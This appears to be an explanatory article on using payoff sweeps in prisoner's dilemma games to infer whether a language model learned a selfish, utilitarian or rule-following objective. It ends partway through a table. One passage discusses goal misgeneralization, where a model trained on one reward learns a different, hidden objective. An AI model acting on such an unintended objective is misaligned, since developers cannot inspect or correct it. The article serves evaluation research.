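# Payoff sweeps and switching points as tests of what objective a language model has learned

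## What a payoff sweep is and what it is meant to reveal

A payoff sweep is a series of otherwise identical games in which an experimenter varies the size of one or more payoffs and records what a player chooses at each size. The switching point is the payoff value at which the player's preferred choice changes. Players with different aims should switch at different values, and some should never switch, so where a player switches, if at all, is evidence about its aim. Economists first ran such experiments on people. Researchers now run them on large language models because training can leave a model with an objective that its developers did not intend and cannot inspect directly. The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

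### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each player either cooperates (stays silent, in Tucker's story) or defects (confesses). Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, gave a small language model the following version, where the first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

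| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff (4 points here). If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward (3), and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment (1). A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff (0). A earns one more point by defecting, whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have gotten by both cooperating.

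The ordering T > R > P > S produces this trap, and every standard definition requires it. Many definitions also require 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the highest joint welfare (the sum of both players' payoffs). In the matrix above, the sums are 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one player exploits the other, and 2 for mutual defection. Without the second condition, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily.

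While the second condition holds, defecting on a cooperator lowers joint welfare, so a player who cares only about joint welfare has no reason to do it. An experimenter who wants to see such a player switch has to leave the textbook game and use payoffs that break this condition. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, deliberately kept to both conditions, partly because choices become hard to interpret when defecting on a cooperator produces a larger total payoff than mutual cooperation. That was sensible for studying what makes people cooperate, but it would be the wrong choice for telling a utilitarian from a rule-follower.

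### One round, two steps, many rounds

In the one-shot game, both players choose once, at the same time, so each must guess what the other will do. That guess can affect a player's choice as much as the player's objective does. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models players who give some weight to the other's payoff but do not know how much weight the other gives to theirs. When the fear of exploitation (P − S) outweighs the temptation to exploit (T − R), the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the other's altruism can support both a cooperative equilibrium and an uncooperative one. Defection may therefore mean that a player is selfish or that they expect the other to defect. A player whose rule is "do not defect against a cooperator" has to guess whether the rule applies.

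In the sequential game, the second mover sees the first player's move before answering, so it doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. David Hume described this situation long before game theory existed, with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer who gets help today has nothing left to gain by helping tomorrow. Likewise, a second mover who has just seen cooperation simply chooses between R and T for itself. However, Kerschbamer (2013), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, points out that once the other person has acted, beliefs about the intentions behind the act may also shape the response. A second mover may cooperate to repay a kindness rather than to maximise the total.

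In a repeated game, a selfish player may cooperate today so that the other player cooperates tomorrow, so cooperation is weak evidence of anything beyond self-interest. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) showed in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* how the final round can reveal whether a player was cooperating only for this reason. They told Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 that a game would last exactly ten rounds. All five cooperated for the first nine. In the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate, GPT-5 defected and the other four still cooperated.

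### Why one matrix cannot reveal an objective

Suppose a model moves second in the game above, sees that the other player has cooperated, and cooperates too. Four candidate objectives each imply a prediction about that choice.

An agent with a selfish objective chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff. It would defect, since 4 is more than 3, so the observed cooperation is evidence against this objective. Three other objectives predict cooperation. A utilitarian agent chooses whatever gives the highest joint welfare, which is 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. A strict deontological agent never breaks a stated rule, such as "do not defect against a cooperator", whatever the payoffs. A threshold-deontological agent keeps the rule until the joint loss from keeping it exceeds a set amount, and here there is no joint loss.

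A model with no objective at all could give the same answer. If the prompt lists "cooperate" first and the model always picks the first option, its behaviour looks the same as cooperating on principle. Showing it a defection instead of a cooperation would not distinguish it from a utilitarian, which would also cooperate again because a joint total of 4 points beats 2.

Changing a payoff is a better test. The table compares the original game with one in which T is 9 and everything else stays the same. The second mover has again seen the other player cooperate.

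| Second mover | T = 4 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects (4 against 3) | Defects (9 against 3) |
| Utilitarian | Cooperates (6 jointly against 4) | Defects (9 jointly against 6) |
| Strict deontological | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Threshold-deontological | Cooperates | Defects if a joint loss of 3 exceeds its limit |
| Always picks the first option ("cooperate") | Cooperates | Cooperates |

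Two values of T are enough to distinguish a utilitarian from a strict rule-follower. A longer series shows roughly where the utilitarian switches, and whether a rule-follower ever switches and at what value. A single-payoff sweep varies one payoff and holds the other three fixed. A star marks its switching point: T* for the temptation, R* for the reward, and S* for the sucker's payoff. The predicted switching points follow from simple algebra on the payoffs.

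A flat response, in which the choice never changes across the sweep, is the hardest result to interpret because a model that strictly follows a rule and one that habitually picks the first option both produce it. Swapping the labels distinguishes the two. Tennant and colleagues took a similar precaution in training. They repeated their baseline run with the two action symbols reversed, and learning followed the same course apart from some early differences.

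Much of the literature on language models describes a model by its cooperation rate under a single set of payoffs, a practice that Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) object to in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. A reader cannot tell from that rate alone whether it is a stable property of the model, an artefact of the chosen numbers and framing, or the product of a quite different decision rule.

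### The reward used in training and the objective learned

The ambiguity matters partly because developers cannot look up the objective a model has learned, which is what the trained model's choices in fact promote. They can look up the reward, which is the number the training procedure assigns to each of the model's actions and uses to adjust the model, but the two may differ.

One of the rewards that Tennant and colleagues used is utilitarian and gives the model the sum of both players' points. Another is deontological and subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the model defects on an opponent whose last move was to cooperate, and otherwise gives zero. With the matrix above, the utilitarian reward against a cooperator is 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, while the deontological reward is zero for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. Both push the model towards cooperation. If the payoffs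 never change during training, a model could earn the maximum under either reward in this situation by learning to maximise the total, to avoid defecting on cooperators, or to answer cooperation with cooperation regardless of the payoffs, so training gives no reason to prefer one of these over another.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model does well in training but learns a different goal from the intended one, which then guides it in situations that training did not cover. Tennant and colleagues worry about this mainly for models trained on human ratings, where the values are implicit in thousands of comparisons and may come to light only after release. They propose writing the moral goal into the reward explicitly, which makes the developers' intention easy to inspect but doesn't show what the model learned. A payoff sweep, which tests the model across a range of payoffs absent from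 training, is one way to find out.

### A sweep with human players

The clearest example with human players, and one of the simplest, is *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016). The study held T at $7, P at $2 and S at $1, and set R at $3, $4, $5 or $6. Each of the 348 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara saw one value of R, chose once and was paid the resulting amount.

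| R | Participants | Share who cooperated | Average guess of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 81 | 23% | 32% |
| $4 | 98 | 34% | 43% |
| $5 | 83 | 51% | 48% |
| $6 | 86 | 60% | 58% |

Purely selfish players would have defected at every value of R, so the experiment is good evidence that many people respond to something besides their own earnings. It is less clear what else they respond to. Gächter and colleagues note that raising R both increases the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection and reduces the extra profit from exploiting a cooperator. Either change could have led people to cooperate.

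Participants also expected more cooperation from others when R was higher. Each extra dollar of R raised the probability of cooperating by about 12 percentage points, but only by about 3 once Charness and colleagues controlled for these expectations. Participants stated their expectations after choosing, and some may have adjusted them to justify the choice. But 199 others who guessed without playing also predicted more cooperation at higher R. Part of the rise therefore probably reflects people who cooperate when they expect others to do the same.

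With the same payoffs and R = $3, a strict utilitarian who thought the other player had a 32 per cent chance of cooperating would expect a joint total of about $7.35 from cooperating and $5.30 from defecting. That person would cooperate at this value of R, the lowest, and at every higher one, while a selfish person would never cooperate. If the population had contained only these two types, holding average beliefs, the line would have been flat. The people who made it rise presumably gave the other player's earnings some weight but less than their own, or followed a norm of reciprocity.

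Cooperation in the table passes one half near R = $5, but that value is not any individual's switching point. The rates of 23, 34, 51 and 60 per cent could come from a group in which each person has a sharp threshold but the thresholds differ, so that a few more people switch at each step. They could also come from a group of identical people who all choose partly at random and lean a little further towards cooperation as R grows. One choice from each person is not enough to tell these groups apart. Charness and colleagues note that, because people's social preferences differ, theories of this kind predict no single value at which everyone switches.

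Gächter and colleagues had each participant play eight different games to see the individual patterns behind such averages. Among students, 67 per cent varied their choice across the games, 25 per cent always defected and 8 per cent always cooperated. Among online workers, the figures were 70, 17 and 13 per cent. Pooling several language models into one curve hides the same kind of mixture.

### From group averages to individual switching points

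Researchers have varied the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma for nearly as long as they have run experiments on it. In 1965 Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published results from seven versions of the game, with ten pairs of people playing each version 300 times. They studied repeated play, where the effects of strategy and payoffs are hard to separate, and surprisingly few studies went on to vary payoffs in a controlled way in one-shot games.

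The idea of inferring a person's preference from the point at which their choice changes draws on choice lists, which economists use to measure attitudes to risk. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave each person a list of paired lotteries, one relatively safe and one risky. The odds of the better prize improve down the list, which makes the risky lottery steadily more attractive. The row at which a person switches to the risky lottery indicates how averse to risk they are. A payoff sweep uses the same design with games instead of lotteries.

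Kerschbamer used a similar approach to sort people into nine types, such as selfish, altruistic and spiteful, by how they value other people's earnings. He criticised earlier tests for choosing among a somewhat arbitrary list of types and for assuming that preferences take a particular mathematical form. Similar criticism applies to tests of language models, because a sweep built around four candidate objectives can show which of the four fits best, but the model's real objective may not be among them.

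Choice lists are easy to give to a language model, since each question can go to a fresh session with no memory of the previous ones. Pal and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind in a repeated game. They fixed R at 10 and S at 0, set T to 10 + x and P to x, and raised x from 0 to 10, so that the gain from defecting in each round grew steadily. GPT-5 cooperated readily at small values of x and came close to always defecting at the largest. Claude Sonnet 4 kept one strategy for every x below 10, defecting only when the other player had just exploited it. This constant strategy is compatible with several objectives. Mutual cooperation gives the highest joint welfare at every x below 10, so a utilitarian would have no reason to change strategy, and even a selfish player can have reason to keep cooperating in a repeated game.

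## Deriving where each objective should switch

To find a switching point, we specify what the agent values, calculate that value for cooperating and for defecting, and solve for the payoff at which the two are equal. The calculation is simplest for a second mover who has seen the other player cooperate, because only two outcomes remain. Either both players get R, or the second mover gets T and the other player gets S, so P does not enter the calculation.

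### After the other player has cooperated

A selfish agent cooperates while T is smaller than R, has no preference when they are equal, and defects once T is larger, so its switching point is T* = R.

A utilitarian agent compares the players' combined payoffs, which are 2R for cooperating and T + S for defecting. It defects once T + S exceeds 2R, so its switching point is T* = 2R − S.

A strict deontological agent with the rule "do not defect against a cooperator" can see that the rule applies. Its decision does not depend on the payoffs, so it cooperates at every T and has no switching point.

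With R = 3 and S = 0, the selfish agent switches at T = 3 and the utilitarian at T = 6. At T = 5, defecting earns the second mover 2 extra points but lowers the pair's total by 1, so the selfish agent defects while the utilitarian and strict agents cooperate. At T = 7, defecting raises the pair's total by 1, and only the strict agent still cooperates.

The same comparisons give switching points for the other payoffs. If R rises while T and S stay fixed, the selfish agent starts cooperating at R* = T and the utilitarian at R* = (T + S)/2. With T = 4 and S = 0, these are 4 and 2. A selfish second mover ignores S, because S goes to the other player. A utilitarian switches from cooperation to defection as S rises past S* = 2R − T, because a higher S reduces the other player's loss from defection. A higher S usually favours cooperation by making it less risky, but here the second mover doesn't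 face that risk.

Many agents will fall between selfish and utilitarian. Suppose an agent adds α times the other player's payoff to its own. It cooperates with a cooperator as long as R + αR is at least T + αS, so it switches at T* = R + α(R − S). This gives the selfish switching point when α is 0 and the utilitarian one when α is 1. Hashidate solves the same condition for the smallest weight at which cooperation is worthwhile, α = (T − R)/(R − S). With R = 3 and S = 0, a switch at T = 4.5 would correspond to a weight of one half.

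That reading assumes the weight is constant, and for people it often isn't. Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, asked 96 students in Zürich what they would do as second movers, both after cooperation and after defection. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 5. Cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight α of at least 20/25, or 0.8. After a defection, the second mover compares S + αT with P + αP, so cooperating requires a weight of only 5/40, or 0.125. With a constant weight, anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator should also cooperate with a defector.

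Only 9 of the 96 students cooperated in both cases, as a utilitarian would, while 45 defected in both, as a selfish player would. But 36 cooperated with cooperators and defected on defectors, which no constant weight can produce. This pattern would fit a person who keeps the rule and otherwise looks after their own interests, or someone whose concern for the other player depends on who is ahead or on how the other has behaved. The choice after a defection is a useful check on a model that appears utilitarian. A model that switches at T = 6 against cooperators but defects on defectors when T + S is larger than 2P isn't maximising the joint total.

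### Why neither switch appears inside the textbook game

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma T is larger than R and P is larger than S, so a selfish agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. It defects whether the gain is 0.01 points or a million, so its choice never changes in a sweep that stays inside the dilemma.

The experimenter has to lower T below R before a selfish agent will cooperate. The game is then a stag hunt, and all three agents cooperate after seeing the other player cooperate. A model that defects at that point has some other objective, such as finishing ahead of the other player, or has misread the payoffs.

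The textbook game also requires 2R > T + S, so T must be less than 2R − S, which is exactly the utilitarian's switching point. With R = 3 and S = 0, the textbook game covers values of T between 3 and 6. A sweep has to go above 6 to show the utilitarian's switch and below 3 to show the selfish one.

Dropping the second condition does little harm in a one-shot game. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) notes that it matters mainly in repeated play and keeps it only for comparison with the standard approach. In *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas* (1995), Kuhn and Moresi complained that a good definition of the game is hard to find, and distinguished pure dilemmas from impure ones. In a pure dilemma, two players who randomise independently cannot both do better on average than if both always cooperated.

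At T = 9, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the dilemma is impure. If each player cooperates with probability 0.7, each expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.21 × 9 + 0.09 × 1 = 3.45 points, compared with 3 from steady cooperation. Each player still has the same kind of selfish temptation to defect, but steady cooperation no longer earns the pair the most points, so a utilitarian and a rule-follower disagree in this region.

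The payoff sweep by Pal and colleagues ended just before the values at which a utilitarian would have to switch. At its last value, x = 10, every outcome gives the pair 20 points, so a utilitarian has no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its strategy only at this value, where it began copying the other player's last move. A utilitarian could have made that change or not, so it isn't evidence for or against a utilitarian objective.

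### When both players choose at once

In simultaneous play an agent has to weigh both of the other player's possible moves. Let q be the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. A utilitarian expects a joint total of 2qR + (1 − q)(T + S) from cooperating and q(T + S) + 2(1 − q)P from defecting. Subtracting one from the other, it cooperates when

q(2R − T − S) + (1 − q)(T + S − 2P) > 0.

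The first term covers the case where the other player cooperates, and there a higher T favours defection, as before. The second covers the case where the other player defects. The other player then collects T only if the utilitarian cooperates, so a higher T favours cooperation. Together, the two terms change the difference by 1 − 2q for each extra point of T. A higher T therefore pushes the utilitarian towards defection when q is above 1/2 and towards cooperation when q is below 1/2. The latter is the reverse of what an experimenter would normally expect from raising the temptation.

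Solving for T when q is above one half gives T* = 2[qR − (1 − q)P]/(2q − 1) − S. A selfish agent's switching point also depends on q, because cooperating now risks getting S instead of P. The agent cooperates only while T is below R − (1 − q)(P − S)/q, and this threshold lies in the stag hunt unless q is 1. The table uses R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Belief that the other cooperates (q) | Selfish T* | Utilitarian T* |
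|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.67 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2.33 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | None |

At q = 0.5, T cancels out of the utilitarian's comparison, and cooperating is always better by R − P, or 2 points. With these payoffs, a utilitarian who thinks the other player is more likely to defect than cooperate also cooperates at every T above 3, so its choice stays the same as T varies over that range, just as a strict rule-follower's does.

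The belief may also change during the sweep. A utilitarian might reasonably expect other players to give in more often as T grows. If its q fell steadily from 0.9 at T = 4 to 0.5 at T = 10 and stayed there, the utilitarian would never switch. An experimenter who assumed a constant q of 0.9 would expect a switch at T = 6.5 and might wrongly conclude that the model was following a rule.

In simultaneous play, R and P are safer to vary than T and S, whose effects have no fixed direction. In the utilitarian's comparison, R has a coefficient of 2q, which is never negative, and P has a coefficient of −2(1 − q), which is never positive. Whatever the utilitarian believes, raising R therefore never makes it less cooperative, and raising P never makes it more cooperative. Hashidate proves more generally that, at any fixed belief, a higher R never raises the altruism a player needs in order to cooperate,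 and a higher P never lowers it.

The strict agent's rule, "do not defect against a cooperator", needs an addition here because it doesn't cover cases where the other player's move is unknown. If the agent refuses to risk a breach, it cooperates whenever q is above zero. If it applies the rule only to cooperation it has seen, it acts on whatever other aim it has. When that aim is its own payoff, it defects throughout the dilemma and looks selfish.

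#### How a higher temptation can raise cooperation

The effect of T through beliefs can also appear among players who are far from utilitarian. In September 2026 Hashidate showed that a higher T can raise the equilibrium probability of cooperation when players give the other's payoff only a small weight. This result is for a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between the two moves.

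Suppose two players each give the other's points a weight of 0.3, and set R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. At T = 5, cooperating with a defector is worth 1.5 to such a player (0.3 times the defector's 5 points) and defecting is worth 1.3, so cooperating is better by 0.2. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3.9 and defecting 5, so cooperating is worse by 1.1. The player is therefore indifferent between the two moves when the other player cooperates with probability 0.2/1.3, or about 15 per cent. If T rises to 5.5, the advantage of cooperating against a defector grows to 0.35 and the disadvantage against a cooperator to 1.6, which raises that probability to 0.35/1.95, or about 18 per cent.

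The effect occurs because the advantage grew proportionally more than the disadvantage. In Hashidate's model, this happens when the weight is below (P − S)/(R − S), which is one third here. The same payoffs also allow equilibria in which one player always cooperates and the other always defects, and a small rise in T doesn't change those. So the result is a reason to doubt that cooperation must fall as T rises, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what players will do.

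A first mover can influence the reply, so its choice also depends on how it expects the second mover to respond to each move. With the payoffs that Miettinen and colleagues used, even a selfish first mover should cooperate if it thinks the second mover would never cooperate after a defection and has at least a 20 per cent chance of cooperating after cooperation. Of the 45 students who always defected as second movers, 13 cooperated as first movers, so someone looking only at first moves would have taken those 13 for cooperators.

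### When the game repeats

Repetition can move the selfish switching point well into the dilemma. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects for ever. This strategy is called grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If it defects now, it gets T once. From the next round on it faces permanent defection, and the best it can do is defect too and collect P each time. It therefore expects T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good while

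R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and solving for T gives T* = (R − δP)/(1 − δ). Defecting later doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every later round. The course handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* treats δ as a discount on later payoffs instead of a chance of continuing, but the algebra is the same.

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.5, the selfish agent cooperates up to T* = 5. The threshold is 3 at δ = 0, as in the one-shot game, and rises to 21 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.6 it is 6, which is also where the utilitarian switches in the one-shot game. An experimenter who found a switch at 6 in a repeated game could easily mistake a patient selfish agent for a utilitarian.

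Changing δ would distinguish them, because the utilitarian's switching point against this partner stays at 2R − S whatever δ is. While T + S is below 2R, steady cooperation gives the highest total in every round. Once T + S is above 2R, the utilitarian does better to defect once, which makes the partner defect for ever, and to cooperate from then on. The pair gets T + S every round, and although the partner collects T from the second round on, the utilitarian cares only about the total.

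The selfish switching point also depends on the partner. A partner who cooperates unconditionally never punishes defection, so T* returns to 3. Tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, punishes a single defection only once if the agent goes back to cooperating. The agent gets T and then S instead of R twice, so it cooperates only while T is at most R + δ(R − S), or 4.5 with δ = 0.5 and S = 0. An experimenter therefore has to tell the model how its partner will behave or treat the selfish switching point as unknown.

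Human behaviour broadly follows the theory. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that cooperation was more likely when it could be part of an equilibrium. When it could not, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette had found the same decline earlier, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

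The formula for the permanent punisher doesn't contain S, because an agent who knows that its partner will start by cooperating never risks getting S. Yet in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), people cooperated more when S was higher, at least in the later games, whether or not they could talk to each other. This is probably because real players don't know their partner's strategy and worry about cooperating alone.

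These formulas help interpret an experiment that Pal and colleagues ran alongside their payoff sweep. They kept T at 5, R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0, and told five language models that the game would end after each round with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Against a permanent punisher, the selfish switching points for T are 201, 21, 11 and 5, so T was below the first three and equal to the last. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change their strategies across the four settings. After mutual cooperation, even a selfish agent that expected permanent punishment would have had no reason to stop cooperating in any of them, so this result doesn't show that the two models were indifferent to incentives. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative in some situations as the game got shorter.

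#### An announced last round

If both players know which round is the last, cooperating in that round cannot lead to later cooperation. A selfish agent's switching point in that round is therefore the same as in a one-shot game, and it defects at every payoff for which the game is a dilemma. If two selfish players each know that the other is selfish and rational, they can extend this reasoning to earlier rounds. Both will defect in the last round whatever happens, so cooperating in the round before it gains nothing either, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it needs strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's reasoning, and that people in long games of fixed length mostly ignore it until the last few rounds.

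A selfish agent should plan differently against a partner who is known to punish defection permanently but doesn't anticipate the end of the game. With m rounds left after the current one, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns mR + T, while defecting now earns T + mP. T cancels, and R is larger than P, so the agent should cooperate until the last round and then defect, whatever the value of T.

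In the ten-round game of Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. This suggests a selfish player that expected its partner to be a conditional cooperator, rather than one that carried backward induction all the way to the first round. Varying T in the early rounds would have shown a flat response, so the experimenter should vary it in the last round. Even there, both players move at once, so a utilitarian's choice still depends on what it believes the other player will do.

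### Multiplying every payoff

Uniform scaling, which multiplies all four payoffs by the same positive number λ, should not change any of the three agents' choices.

When every payoff is multiplied by a positive λ, the selfish second mover defects if λT > λR. Dividing both sides by λ gives the original condition, T > R. The utilitarian's condition for defecting, λT + λS > 2λR, likewise reduces to T + S > 2R. The strict agent's choice doesn't depend on the payoffs, so scaling doesn't affect it. With a belief q, or over many rounds, every expected total is a sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities. Scaling therefore multiplies the difference between the expected totals for cooperating and defecting by λ without changing its sign, provided that the beliefs stay the same.

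Scaling the payoffs changes the switching point when it is measured in points. If R rises from 3 to 30 and S stays at 0, the utilitarian's T* rises from 6 to 60. T also grows tenfold, so it stays on the same side of T*. To compare sweeps at different scales, an experimenter should divide T by R or use another ratio of payoffs.

Han and colleagues state that the prediction assumes the agent cares only about the stated payoffs and that its choices don't depend on how the numbers are written. The payoffs must also measure value directly. For example, an agent that cared about its own points only up to a total of 10 would prefer 4 points to 3 but have no preference between 40 and 30. Agents with a threshold τ or a fixed penalty ξ can also change their choices as λ changes, because those amounts don't grow with λ. The cooperation rates of the commercial models that Han and colleagues tested did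 change with scale.

### Predictions for each payoff

The table shows the effect of raising λ, or of raising one payoff while the others stay fixed. The columns for second movers assume the other player has cooperated. The simultaneous column assumes a fixed belief q strictly between 0 and 1. The repeated column assumes a partner who punishes forever and a δ strictly between 0 and 1.

| Raised | Selfish, second mover | Utilitarian, second mover | Strict, second mover | Utilitarian, simultaneous | Selfish, repeated |
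|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Defects above R | Defects above 2R − S | Always cooperates | Towards cooperation if q < 1/2, towards defection if q > 1/2 | Defects above (R − δP)/(1 − δ) |
| R | Cooperates above T | Cooperates above (T + S)/2 | Always cooperates | Towards cooperation | Cooperates above (1 − δ)T + δP |
| P | No effect | No effect | Always cooperates | Towards defection | Defects above [R − (1 − δ)T]/δ |
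| S | No effect | Defects above 2R − T | Always cooperates | Same direction as T | No effect |
| λ | No effect | No effect | Always cooperates | No effect | No effect |

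## When a rule gives way to high stakes

The strict agent keeps its rule even when breaking it would add a billion points to joint welfare, which is hard to accept if the points stand for something like lives. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. Consequentialist theories, of which utilitarianism is the best known, judge acts by their results alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives a stock problem case for deontology in which someone has hidden a nuclear device and torturing one innocent person is the only way to save ten, a thousand or a million people. Robert Nozick called such cases "moral catastrophes".

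The encyclopedia lists six ways for a deontologist to respond and describes only two of them as very plausible. One is to let the catastrophe happen, as Kant's position requires. The other is threshold deontology, which holds that the rule applies until the consequences of following it become bad enough, after which the consequences determine what is right.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission's report on the interrogation of terrorist suspects. According to *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000), Moore holds that one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if the number is large enough. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes him as holding that almost no decision a real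 interrogator faces would reach this threshold, and that below it the ban is as strict as it is for an absolutist. Moore compares the rule to a dam, behind which water can rise a long way before any spills over. Thomas Nagel suggested that killing an innocent person might become permissible once fifty lives are at stake.

An agent with a threshold as high as Moore's would make the same choice across any ordinary range of payoffs. If a sweep finds no switching point, the agent may therefore be following an absolute rule, or the sweep may not have raised the stakes high enough.

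### The charge that any threshold is arbitrary

One objection to threshold deontology is that it cannot explain why torture should become permissible at a thousand lives rather than at nine hundred or two thousand. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (Ellis, 1992) develops this objection most fully. In its example, terrorists threaten to kill some hostages unless you murder one person. Act 1 is murdering one to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. The threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so it seems that some act in the series must be the first right one. But nobody can give a reason for choosing that act over its neighbours, and the difference between right and wrong is not supposed to be arbitrary.

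Ellis attributes the problem to the lack of a common measure. A driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital can weigh the risk to life from speeding against the risk to life from delay, because the speed limit exists to reduce risk to life. A deontologist holds that murder is wrong in itself, not because of its effects, so it is unclear how to weigh that wrongness against any number of lives saved.

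Some deontologists reply that a wise person can judge where the line falls. Ellis answers that judgement needs a basis, and nobody has explained how to weigh the two considerations. Others say that the line exists but we don't know where it is. Ellis finds this bizarre, since nothing we could still learn about the 27th act seems able to make it the first right one. The most popular reply is that the change is gradual, like the change from red to orange. But we need a reason to place a blurred boundary between 50 and 60 as much as we need one to place a sharp boundary at 56.

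Cook accepts a version of the gradual view and tries to justify it. On his account the threshold is a range. Killing one person to save between 50 and 100 might be permissible but not required, and above 100 it would be required. People's considered moral intuitions, pooled democratically, fix the ends of the range. Alexander, whom Cook quotes, had already said that even near-universal agreement on a threshold of 56 would leave him wanting a deeper explanation. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, denies that the threshold is a foreign addition to deontology. On his view, the more stringent obligation takes priority both below and above the threshold. This makes threshold deontology more unified, but we can use it to locate the threshold only if we can measure stringency without first deciding which obligation should take priority.

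None of these replies fully answers Ellis, at least as far as justification goes.

We can run a sweep without settling that dispute, because an agent can have a threshold it can't justify, just as a buyer can have a maximum price they can't justify. The replies lead to different predictions, though. An agent of the kind Cook describes could answer either way across a range of payoffs. Nozick, whom Ellis quotes, imagined an abrupt change, which would show up as a sharp switch.

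Alexander also objects that once the threshold is reached, the view allows people to be sacrificed as expendable resources. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies that the rule still applies above the threshold even though breaking it is permissible. Someone who rightly kills one person to save 10,001 should feel a kind of remorse that someone who saves 10,000 by giving to charity should not. A sweep records only choices, so it cannot be used to distinguish an agent that feels this remorse from one that does not.

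### The threshold as a prediction

To get a definite switching point, suppose that the agent must maximise joint welfare once the threshold is passed. (If breaking the rule were merely permitted there, the agent could keep it for ever and never switch.) A second mover who has seen cooperation then defects only when

T + S − 2R > τ.

The agent breaks the rule when the joint loss from keeping it, T + S − 2R, reaches τ. Its switching point is therefore T* = 2R − S + τ, the utilitarian's switching point plus τ. With R = 3, S = 0 and τ = 100, the agent switches at T = 106.

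A switch at 106 is weak evidence of a threshold by itself. An agent with no rule would also switch there if it gave the other player's points about 34 times the weight of its own, since 3 + 34.3 × 3 is about 106. Scaling up all payoffs by the same factor can distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't change the weighing agent's choice but makes the threshold τ smaller relative to the payoffs.

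At T = 8, breaking the rule adds 2 points to joint welfare, far below the threshold agent's cutoff of 100. Multiplying every payoff by λ makes this gain 2λ, so the agent's switching point is λ = 50, above which it defects. At that point T is 400 and R is 150, and defecting yields a joint 400 against 300 for cooperating. Scale doesn't affect the choices of the selfish, utilitarian or strict agents.

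At T = 4, breaking the rule lowers joint welfare by 2 points. Scaling up the payoffs makes that loss larger, so the threshold agent should not break the rule at any scale. In general, the agent switches at λ = τ/(T + S − 2R) if the denominator is positive, and never switches otherwise. Starting from T = 16, where breaking the rule adds 10 points, the agent should switch at λ = 10. Sweeps from different starting games should therefore all give the same τ.

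### A rule with a price

A fixed-penalty agent maximises its own payoff minus a constant penalty, ξ, each time it breaks the rule. It defects on a cooperator when its gain from doing so, T − R, exceeds ξ. Tennant and colleagues trained a model on a reward of this form, which combined game points with a penalty for defecting on a cooperator.

The table gives the predictions for a second mover who has seen cooperation, with R = 3, S = 0, and both τ and ξ set to 100.

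| Agent | Raising T alone | Scaling the game with T = 8 | Scaling the game with T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
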